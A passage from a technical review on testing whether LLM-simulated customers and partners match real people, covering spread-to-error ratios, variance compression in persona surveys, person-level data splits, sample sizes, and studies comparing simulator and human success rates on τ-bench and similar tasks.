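where the angle brackets mean an average. The factor $(n+1)/n$ corrects for the small number of partners. A ratio well below 1 suggests too little spread, and one well above 1 suggests too much. Ho, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Examining reliability of seasonal to decadal sea surface temperature forecasts*, describe a ratio near 1 as a necessary condition for reliability, which means that forecast probabilities match how often things happen.

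Suppose that people and simulated customers both have a standard deviation of 12 words, but the simulated customers type 20 words too many on average. With nine partners per person, the numerator is 10/9 × 144 = 160, and the denominator is 160 plus the squared bias of 400, or 560. The ratio is the square root of 160/560, or 0.53, even though the spread is exactly right. The developer could raise the ratio to 1 by increasing the simulated customers' standard deviation to about 23 words, but they would still be too wordy and would now be almost twice as varied as real people. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, warn that tuning weather forecasts in this way can make them worse even as the diagnostics improve.

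### What a flat histogram can miss

Two faults can also cancel out. In one of Dirkson and Buehner's simulations, the members of an ensemble had four times the truth's variance over time, yet the histogram was flat and the spread matched the error. Whenever the forecast was far from the long-term average, the truth tended to lie among the least extreme members. Simulated customers would have equivalent faults if they exaggerated the difference between simple and complicated tasks and also varied too much within each task. The first fault pushes real people toward the end bins and the second pushes them toward the middle, so the pooled histogram can still be flat. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking averages, variances and correlations separately.

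Flat histograms on individual measures don't show that the measures are related to each other as they are in real people, either. Suppose chattier real customers are always more patient, while chattier simulated customers are always less patient. If the simulated customers match the real ones' ranges of chattiness and patience, both histograms will be flat, even though hardly any simulated customer resembles a real one. To catch this, the developer can put the two measures on a common scale, add them, and rank each real customer's total among the simulated totals. In the most extreme case, every simulated customer has the same total, because more of one trait always means equally less of the other. Real customers' totals are higher or lower, so they all land in the first or last bin.

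Such mismatches occur in simulated surveys. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews research in which neither persona prompts nor retraining reproduced the correlations between people's answers in the World Values Survey.

### Words beginning with F

Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, studied variation in a simple task, using recordings of 106 people who had each said as many words beginning with F as they could in one minute. The people averaged about 17 words. The researchers then asked language models to play each person, giving them the person's age, years of education and number of correct words. They tested 34 models in 45 configurations and excluded those that didn't stay close to the right number of words.

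| Source of the 106 word lists | Distinct words | Words on only one list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most varied model | 226 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 158 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |

All four sources produced about 1,790 words in total. The prompt specified how long the models' lists should be, so a developer who checked only length would have concluded that the models varied as much as people. Newer models weren't reliably more varied, and Claude models usually produced fewer distinct words when they reasoned before answering.

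Qiu and colleagues also pooled lists from different models. For each of the 106 people, they randomly picked one list from the models' attempts to play that person, and they repeated this 1,000 times. The pooled lists contained 179 distinct words on average and never more than 214, so pooling produced less variety than using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. Mixing models added few new words because, on average, 74% of the smaller vocabulary in each pair of models also appeared in the larger one. It also replaced many of the most varied model's lists with more repetitive ones.

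The task covers one letter in one language, and three facts are a thin description of a person. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that richer descriptions or other prompts might reduce the shortfall. But they compared equal numbers of lists of similar length, so a smaller sample doesn't explain it.

### Compressed variance in simulated surveys

Researchers noticed early that simulated survey respondents vary too little. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), initial optimism came from evidence that language models given demographic descriptions could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues reported that the simulated answers misrepresented variation across the population and within groups. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real respondents with simulated copies of them and found similar averages but consistently lower variance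 among the copies. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a model's answers clustered near the center of the scale, while people more often agreed or disagreed strongly.

A larger test in October 2026 showed that total variance can hide much of the problem. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built a persona for each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 of the respondent's own answers, including age, education, income and 21 personal values. As each persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions on subjects such as trust, religion and climate change.

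The researchers used a regression to split the variance in the answers into a part that the persona predicts and a part that it doesn't. The table gives each part's average over the 15 questions, as a share of the total variance in people's answers.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Predicted by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
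| Not predicted by the persona | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Most human variation is between people with the same description, and Gemini reproduces less than a third of that. It makes up much of the shortfall by exaggerating the differences between descriptions, so its total variation is not far below the human total and its population looks almost wide enough. On six questions, including whether most people can be trusted, its answers varied more than people's did. On interest in politics, both models' answers varied far less. About 20% of people said they were not at all interested, compared with 0.1% of the simulated respondents.

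Each simulated respondent answers somewhat like a group average. The simulated answers had a correlation of 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer for people of the same description, compared with 0.44 for real people's own answers. Their correlations with the answers of the particular person behind each persona were 0.28 and 0.26. Models like these may be useful for comparing broad groups, but they are a poor source of varied customers within a group.

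Repeating the questions didn't restore the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, and the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance that the persona leaves unexplained in people's answers. If a developer used nine such runs for each real person, the ratio of spread to error would be roughly 0.36, even before counting any bias.

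The simulated answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated. The formula for the number of directions, applied to the correlations between the 15 questions, gave 9.7 for people and just over 5 for each model. So the simulated respondents would fail a joint test even if someone corrected the spread on every question.

The variance in human behavior that the persona doesn't predict includes passing moods and careless answers as well as lasting differences between people. A developer simulating a survey may not want to reproduce all of it. But a simulated population used to test an assistant should include it, because real customers are also moody and careless.

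### Partners with human reaction times

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) tried to produce human-like variation by giving simulated partners human cognitive limits, without imitating recorded play or rewarding diversity. They used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires a main engine and side thrusters to land a craft on a pad.

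The 45 trained partners could react and perceive only about as well as people can. Each partner saw the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, took another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then had to wait before it could act again. It also failed to notice small changes in speed or tilt. The delays and thresholds varied by partner and came from ranges in studies of human perception and movement.

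To see whether the partners played like people, the team had 20 people play ten games each and compared them with the partners on 22 features, such as how long they held each key. To put a number on the difference between two groups, A and B, they used a statistic called energy distance:

$$\text{energy distance} = 2\,d_{AB} - d_{AA} - d_{BB}$$

Here $d_{AB}$ is the average distance between a member of A and a member of B, while $d_{AA}$ and $d_{BB}$ are the average distances between two members of the same group. The result is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. The constrained partners were 4.12 from the people, compared with 7.41 for ordinary trained agents. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, so the constrained partners were still easy to tell from people.

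The constrained partners also varied less than people. People held the main engine key for an average of 562 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds between players. The partners averaged 353 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 49 milliseconds. If both distributions were normal, about 78% of people would hold the key longer than all nine partners in a rank histogram. Correcting only the average would still leave about two thirds of people in the two end bins, so this population is too narrow as well as biased.

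The same population was the most varied in the study when measured by how much agents' scores depended on their partner. Simmons and colleagues paired several kinds of trained agent with partners from four populations and averaged each kind of agent's score with each partner. For every kind of agent, the standard deviation of these averages was more than 100 points across the constrained partners, compared with 7 to 29 points across the partners in each of the other populations. The constrained partners therefore differed greatly in how hard they were to work with, but much less than people in how long they held the main engine key.

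Physical limits account for only some of the ways players differ. People tended to favor one side thruster, much more than the constrained partners did. People also left all the controls alone 45% of the time, almost exactly as often as the ordinary agents, while the constrained partners did so only 31% of the time. Simmons and colleagues describe the comparison as a small pilot and plan a larger study in which 100 people will play with the trained agents. The 20 pilot players were all new to the game and came from the researchers' department and its circle of colleagues, so a broader group might vary more.

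## Testing a population against people it was not built from

A simulated population can match the people whose data shaped it without resembling anyone else, so a developer needs to test it against people whose data it was not built from.

### Splitting by person

Many people contribute several conversations to a dataset, so a developer who splits the conversations at random will put some of the same people in both the data used to build the population and the data used to test it. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, measured the effect of this kind of overlap by training a program to recognize six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs, from the smartphone recordings of 30 people. When they split the recordings at random, the error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they kept each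 person's recordings together in either the training set or the test set, the error rate was 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30.

They explain the difference with a hypothetical diagnosis. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2, so speed alone is a poor guide to who is ill. But a program trained on nine recordings of the healthy person who walks at 0.4 will label the tenth correctly because it recognizes the person. A user simulator could similarly score well by reproducing one frequent customer's greeting. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports that the problem is worst when a few people contribute many records, so limiting the number of conversations per person also helps.

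The right way to split data between training and testing depends on whom the population should represent. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) holds out 128 of 1,288 people to test whether a simulator can imitate people it was not trained on, although the simulator still receives a few earlier conversations from each of them. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) trains simulators of five particular users and tests them on other conversations with the same users. That split makes sense if the aim is to imitate those five, but it doesn't test whether the simulators can imitate anyone else.

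Some tests give simulators more information about the people they imitate than is obvious. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents to make things like games and web apps. Several of the simulators used a profile of the user that the team had extracted from the same session it used for scoring. These simulators would probably do worse at imitating people when less information about them was available.

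### Fixing the measures beforehand

Even with a split by person, the test is no longer independent if the developer looks at the results, adjusts the population and tests it on the same people again. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* recommends isolating the test data from the beginning or running a preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to a plan before they collect new data.

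A developer who chooses the settings or measures after seeing the results can greatly change the answer. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeats a well-known survey simulation with different settings and finds correlations between the human and simulated patterns of association ranging from 0.23 to 0.84.

The measures must also detect the faults that matter. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues checked this by planting ten faults in a simulator, such as instructions to approve broken work, state all its requirements at the start, or favor one agent. They then applied evaluation methods from four earlier studies. Two methods detected six faults, one detected five, and one, from the study with the air purifier, detected none. Their own measures detected all ten. That result is less impressive because the same team chose the faults, and a fault counted as detected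 if any one measure responded to it.

The measures of similarity between populations still failed to detect one fault, ending conversations too early. The unmodified simulator talked for longer than real people, so cutting its conversations short made the simulated population more similar to the real one. A developer who relied on those measures would have preferred the simulator that ended conversations before checking the work.

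### Comparing people with people

Paglieri and colleagues scored their personas against a human ceiling, and Mehri and colleagues did much the same with user simulators. A developer can get such a ceiling by randomly splitting the held-out people into two halves, applying the same measure to them, and repeating this with many splits.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at Google in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant, and compared two groups of 300 conversations using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For conversation length, this is the largest gap, at any turn, between the two groups' shares of conversations that had ended by that turn. The statistic was 0.03 between the two human groups and ranged from 0.34 to 0.79 between people and three simulators.

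The two human groups contained different conversations but probably many of the same people, since participants averaged more than four conversations each. The groups may therefore have looked more alike than two groups with no people in common would. This hardly matters here because the simulators were so much further from the human groups, but it could matter for a simulator that came close to them.

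The statistic also depends on group size, because small samples differ more by chance. Two random samples of 300 from the same continuous distribution typically have a statistic of about 0.07, while two samples of 30 have one of about 0.2. A developer who compares 30 people with 30 simulated customers and gets 0.2 therefore has no evidence of a difference and little evidence of a match.

### How many people to recruit

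If a share $p$ of people show some behavior, the probability that nobody in a random sample of $n$ people shows it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The developer needs to sample 299 people to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that 1 in 100 people show, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. A sample of 451 people has about a 10% chance of missing a behavior that 1 in 200 people show, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 598 people. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a behavior takes about $3/p$ people, where $p$ is the fraction of people who show it.

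The formula uses the number of people, not the number of conversations. If 60 people have five conversations each, the sample contains 300 conversations but has only a 45% chance of including anyone with a habit found in 1 in 100 people.

A sample that is large enough overall may also be too small for particular groups. *Wrong Together* (2026) cites research in which simulated survey respondents represented some populations more closely than others, and an assistant's success rate can differ by dialect. A developer should therefore report results for each group separately. If a group makes up 5% of customers, a random sample of 200 will include about ten of its members. If the assistant succeeds with half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 96 people from that group. The developer can recruit extra people from small groups and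 weight them less in the overall average.

This also makes some rare behavior much easier to find. Suppose 10% of that group have a habit that no other customers have, which makes it a 1-in-200 behavior overall. The developer would need 598 random customers to have a 95% chance of seeing it, but only 29 customers from the group.

### Estimating what the sample missed

The formula above requires a guess at $p$. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't, because it uses the behaviors that appear exactly once in the sample. If $N_1$ kinds of behavior appear once among $n$ people, the estimated probability that the next person will do something nobody in the sample did is

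$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose a developer sorts 200 customers by how they identify their order (the numbers are invented). Three common ways account for 180 customers, four less common ways account for 14, and six ways appear once each, such as sending a photo of the box. The estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

This works because each customer can be treated as new and compared with the other 199. Six of the 200 identified the order in a way that no other customer did, so about 3% of customers are new relative to everyone else. A simulated population that contains exactly the 13 ways in the sample would reproduce everything in the sample but still lack the behavior of about 3% of new customers.

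The same reasoning applies to Qiu and colleagues' word lists. Of the roughly 1,790 words people said, 201 appeared on only one list, so about 11% of the words from another similar person would be new. For Gemini 3 Pro's lists, the figure is about 1%, but this estimates how much another list from Gemini would add. A developer who calculated it from simulated data alone might wrongly conclude that hardly anything was left to find.

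The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts behavior. If every differently worded message counts as its own kind, nearly every kind appears only once and the estimate approaches 100%. The estimate also doesn't show which behaviors are missing. The missing 3% might be harmless ways of typing an order number, or the behavior of customers whom the assistant always fails.

### Treating one model as reality

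Climate scientists can't test their models against a future that hasn't happened, so they use a substitute called a model-as-truth test. They remove one model from the ensemble and treat its output as the real climate. They then weight or select the remaining models to match its simulated past, and check whether the result also matches its simulated future, which they already know. They repeat the test with each model in turn as the truth.

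The test is too easy if the ensemble contains near-copies. Suppose a developer has four user simulators, two of which are almost the same. The developer treats each simulator in turn as the real customers, finds which of the other three best matches it on returns, and uses that one to predict the assistant's success rate on cancellations. In this invented example, when either near-copy stands in for the real customers, the developer picks the other near-copy and the prediction is off by 1 point. When either of the remaining two stands in, the prediction is off by 12 points. The average error is 6.5 points, but none of the simulators is a near-copy of the real customers, so 12 points is a better guide to the error the developer will see with them.

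Climate scientists therefore remove obvious duplicates first. In *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties*, Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues (2018) had 81 runs from 38 models but kept one run from each of 21 institutes for this test. Errors that all the models share remain after duplicates are removed, and they still make the models resemble one another more than they resemble the real climate. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient.

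A common practice in cooperative AI has the same weakness. Researchers train an agent with one population of partners and test it with a second population generated by the same procedure. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo did this in Overcooked. They generated 16 training partners by rewarding differences in play and saving agents at several stages of training, then generated 16 evaluation partners in the same way. Their agent, IAD, had the highest average score with the evaluation partners in each of the five kitchens.

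This result shows that IAD learned more than the quirks of 16 individuals. But the same procedure produced both populations, so they can share the same gaps. If the procedure never produces a cook who forgets about the soup, neither population will include one, and the test can't show what the agent would do with such a cook.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested IAD with a human proxy and with 24 people. IAD outscored HiPT, an earlier method, in every kitchen when playing with people, and the easier test with the proxy also favored IAD. They recruited 30 people and excluded those who didn't complete both sessions. People who give up may well be the ones who found an agent hardest to work with, so researchers should report how many people left and which agent each was playing with when they did.

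The climate version suggests a stricter test for simulated partners, in which a developer holds out every partner made by one method. The developer could train an agent with partners made by several other methods, test it with the held-out partners, and then repeat the process with a different method held out each time. With user simulators, one company's model could stand in for real customers during testing, with all of that company's models excluded from training. Even then, all the simulators might be too polite, and only a test with real people would reveal it.

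### What carries over

A population that matches held-out people has matched them on particular tasks and measures, at a particular time. Abramowitz and colleagues use the word transitivity for whether a fit in one setting carries over to another. Their questions translate fairly directly:

| | Climate models | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Does a fit to past decades carry over to future ones, or a fit to monthly data to daily extremes? | Does a fit to this year's users carry over to next year's, or a fit to first conversations to tenth ones? |
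| Measure | Does a fit on temperature patterns carry over to climate sensitivity? | Does a fit on message length carry over to the assistant's success rate? |
| Place | Does a fit in one region carry over to another? | Does a fit on one task or group of people carry over to another? |

Herger and colleagues' results show why each question needs its own test. They first selected models that together matched the pretend reality's average temperatures from 1956 to 2013. This improved the match for 2071 to 2100 almost as much as in the selection period, because models that are too warm now tend to stay too warm. When they selected models by temperature trends instead, the match improved a lot in the selection period, but the improvement quickly disappeared in the future period.

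Even selecting climate models on their averages hardly helped Herger and colleagues predict how much temperatures would change over the century. By analogy, a simulator that matches how much people usually type may still do so next year, but it may not predict how people respond to a redesigned assistant. If a developer chose the simulator because its messages, like people's, had become shorter over six months, that match may have been luck.

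Fitting one measure can even make others worse. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, summarizes later work by Herger and others on Australian rainfall. They found that tuning an ensemble to one variable degraded its estimates of others and made its uncertainty range too narrow. They got better results by tuning a separate ensemble to each of several variables and then merging the ensembles.

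User simulators have similar mismatches. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators, and MIMESIS-9B tied for second in how closely its behavior matched that of real users as a group, with 82 points out of 100. But it came last, with 27 points, in how closely the ranking of nine AI agents based on its reactions matched the ranking based on real users' reactions. The best simulator on that measure scored 57, and it scored 79 on group behavior. Nine agents are too few for a precise ranking, but a developer who wants to compare agents should test directly whether a simulator ranks them as real users do.

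### A deliberately poor assistant

Developers often use simulators to test assistants that don't exist yet, so they need to know whether a simulator would react to a new assistant the way people would. Meshi and colleagues designed ConvApparel to test this. They randomly sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately poor assistant. It subtly misread requests, inserted fun facts, returned to questions the shopper had already answered, and used a weakened product search. Participants reported frustration more often with it than with the good assistant (0.16 against 0.06) and satisfaction less often (0.23 against 0.38).

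Meshi and colleagues then tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. One received only written instructions, including one to quit if it became too annoyed. Another also received the three most similar human conversations as examples at each turn. They retrained the third on human conversations. For the main test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good assistant, and the simulators then talked to the poor one. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between each simulator and the people who used the poor assistant. A lower value means a closer match.

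| | Instructions only | With examples | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Words typed | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Stating preferences | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The simulators that used human data were closer to people on most of the 11 measures. In a blog post also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe the simulator with only instructions as unnaturally polite and patient with the poor assistant. The other two showed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, although they had no examples of people dealing with a poor assistant.

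These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the retrained simulator has learned how people react to bad service. Another version, retrained on conversations with both assistants, was further from people on eight of the 11 measures when it talked to the poor assistant. More relevant data should have helped, so some of the differences between simulators may come from chance variation in training. The statistics also compare only behavior with the poor assistant, not how behavior changes between assistants, so a simulator that always sounded grumpy could match people without reacting to the assistant at all.

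Frustration is also hard to measure from a transcript. A language model rated it in the simulated conversations. When the team checked this model against participants' own reports, the correlation was only about 0.17, and the model exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. Human raters who read the transcripts did no better, with a correlation of 0.12.

The test held out an assistant but no participants. Each participant had four tasks, so nearly everyone who used the poor assistant had probably also used the good one. This overlap is less serious than in Saeb and colleagues' example because nobody told the simulators which participant to imitate. A stricter test would hold out both participants and an assistant. It would also include other kinds of poor assistant, such as one that talks too much, since Meshi and colleagues tested only one kind.

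They also trained a program to tell human conversations from simulated ones, and it classified about 99% of them correctly. But when its simulated training examples came only from the simulator with written instructions, it classified nearly all the retrained simulator's conversations as human. A detector like this also needs transitivity, because it may recognize only the faults of the simulators it was trained on.

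### When people change

People also change their behavior as they get used to AI, as the players in Carroll and colleagues' trial did. Over months, customers may learn that three words work as well as three sentences, or that the assistant will wait while they look for a receipt. An assistant trained with a simulated population can therefore change the behavior the population was supposed to match.

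The mix of users can change even if no individual does. Suppose experienced users type 6 words per message and newcomers type 20 (invented numbers). If the share of experienced users rises from 20% to 50%, the average falls from 17.2 words to 13. A developer who saw only the average might make every simulated customer terser, when the right fix is to raise the share of experienced customers. Recording how long each person has used the assistant would show that the mix had changed.

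To test for change directly, a developer can build the population from people recorded before some date and test it on different people recorded afterwards. The difference in how well it matches people from the two periods gives a rough idea of how quickly it goes out of date. This may underestimate the effect of the next release if the assistant barely changed between the periods. Trying the new assistant with a few dozen new people before release would help, but they would all be beginners with it, so the developer would have to invite some of them back.

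## Whether results with simulated partners match results with people

A developer who tests an assistant on simulated customers usually wants a result, such as a success rate or a choice between two versions. Simulated customers who behave like people in most ways can still give the wrong result. Suppose they write, hesitate and complain like people, but never notice when a refund is going to the wrong card. An assistant that often picks the wrong card will fail more often in simulation than with people, who would correct it. Unrealistic customers can also give the right result. If they write in stilted paragraphs where people would write fragments, the success rate will still be right if the assistant handles both equally well.

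### Three kinds of agreement

Results with a simulated population can agree with human results on an assistant's score, on the ranking of several assistants, or on the effect of a change. In this invented example, a developer tests two versions of an assistant:

| | Old version | New version | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| Population A | 75% | 81% | +6 points |
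| Population B | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| Population C | 64% | 62% | −2 points |

Population A overstates both versions' scores by 15 points but gets the difference between them exactly right. With Population B, the better version scores higher, but a modest improvement looks much larger than it is. Population C has by far the most accurate scores, yet the worse version scores higher. If each score can be off by 4 points, the difference between two scores can be off by 8, which is enough to reverse a real difference of 6. An error that is the same for both versions cancels out, so a developer comparing versions can tolerate a large constant error better than a small one that varies between them.

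### Thirty-one simulators and one assistant

The largest comparison of scores comes from Zhou and colleagues, who recorded the air purifier conversations. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The assistant was GPT-5.2 in every conversation. Eighteen of the 31 were GPT, Claude and Gemini models, the newest of which included GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nine were open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and four were models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human.

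To summarize how closely each simulator matched people, the team built the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores cover behavior, namely communication style, how customers give information, how they handle clarification, and how they react to errors. If a behavior has rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ among people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

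For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. The fifth score compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the assistant after a conversation. The sixth compares success rates. The team grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and human success across the groups, weighting each group by its number of tasks:

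$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, and $N$ is the total. The sixth score is 100 minus this error in percentage points.

| Simulator | Average of the four behavior scores | Calibration error (points) | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 91.7 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
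| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.5 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.3 | 8.1 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 34.7 | 19.2 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models but scored well below the human 92.7. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, scored 74.7, which was 13 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

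Simulators that behave more like people don't reliably produce more accurate success rates. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest average for behavior but one of the larger calibration errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the third-lowest average for behavior, yet its success rates were as close to people's as one group of participants' were to another's. Across all 31 simulators, the rank correlation between closeness in behavior and closeness in success rates is about 0.13. The calibration errors are uncertain by two or three points, which weakens any correlation, but a developer still couldn't have used these behavior scores to find the simulator with the most accurate success rates.

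With most general-purpose simulators, the assistant succeeded more often than it did with people, at rates of up to 77.8% against 63.6%. The four specialized models gave rates below the human one, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following complicated instructions. They attribute the inflated rates to an "easy mode" that simulators create. Politeness markers appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's. Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers before the assistant asked. When something went wrong, they politely suggested another approach, while people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves, as one participant did by typing "Wrong reservation" twice.

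This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't change one behavior at a time to see which ones mattered. The closest they came was a persona prompt, which they tried with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. It cut the share of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on those tasks, and made the simulator put less of what it had to say into its first two messages, as people do. Yet the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Because the prompt also made the simulator express uncertainty about twice as often as people, the experiment doesn't rule out the explanation, but fixing the obvious faults evidently isn't enough to reduce the error.

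Agreement on success is also weak evidence of agreement on satisfaction. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check as successful, and a third of those that passed as failures or only partly successful. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the scale and slightly underestimated how often the assistant had completed the task. A developer who uses a simulator's ratings has to check them separately from its success rates.

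### Errors that depend on the task and the customer

Seshadri and colleagues first measured how much the choice of simulator changes an assistant's success rate. With GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% when GPT-4o did, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a developer who switched the simulator from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between two tests could mistake the effect for a nine-point improvement in the assistant.

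The researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of these 18 tasks. For the American participants, the simulations underestimated the assistant's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

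The design accounts for part of the first error. A simulated rate of 0%, if wrong, can only be too low. Five failures in a row also don't prove that a task is impossible, since a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times. If all true rates were equally common, tasks with five failures would succeed about 14% of the time on another run, so a fairer comparison is 31% with people against 14% in simulation. The same correction hardly changes the second error, since it only lowers the 60% to 57%. With three tasks at each level, though, one unusual task could account for much of either gap.

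The fit also depended on who the customers were. Across all ages, the calibration error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants from the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. In that age group, the error was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for Indians and for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap in the assistant's success between the two American groups grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the assistant succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers, although the latter group had only 22 participants.

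Seshadri and colleagues tried two simple changes to the simulator's prompt. Telling it to be polite only once or twice per conversation reduced the calibration error for Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai improved the fit with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya worsened the fit with Kenyans by 8.6 points.

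The failures also differed in who caused them. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They judged the assistant alone to be at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. In most of the human failures, the customer had misunderstood the task or left something out. A developer who read only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's mistakes and might never teach it to catch mistakes made by customers.

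### Where the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators usually overstate success, while Seshadri and colleagues found that they understate it on the hardest tasks. These findings are compatible, because the simulated success rate in Seshadri and colleagues' study was still too high on average. Across the 18 tasks, the assistant succeeded in 50% of the simulated runs and with 45.2% of the American participants. The size of this gap can't be compared with the one Zhou and colleagues found, because Seshadri and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that gave a simulated success rate of 50%.

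Both teams tested GPT-4o as a simulator, and its calibration error was 9.6 points in one study and 15.1 in the other. The designs differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks that people did | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail only |
| Participants | 451, United States | About 40 in most of nine groups, four countries |
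| Simulators compared with people | 31 | GPT-4o |
| How the team graded difficulty | Average success across all the simulators | Five runs with the simulator under test |

Grading difficulty by the simulator's own runs tends to increase the calibration error because chance errors in those runs affect the grades, as in the tasks with five failures. Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations that a language model judged to be good role-play, which may have affected the human success rate. In a check against a researcher's judgments, the model rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that the researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject clumsy or careless customers, the assistant's true success rate with people was lower than 63.6%, and the simulators overstated it by more than the measured gap.

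The studies also differ on message length. Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues counted 13.4 words per message for simulated customers and 12.6 for speakers of Standard American English. Seshadri and colleagues may have reduced the difference by removing descriptions of the customer's personality from their instructions and giving people and simulators the same opening line.

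### Ranking several assistants

In both studies, people talked to only one assistant, so neither team could test whether simulators rank assistants correctly. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 107 people talk to nine assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small Phi-3 models. The participants had 909 conversations about math problems or documents they wanted to write, and rated the assistant after each one. GPT-4o then played the same users, and a second copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

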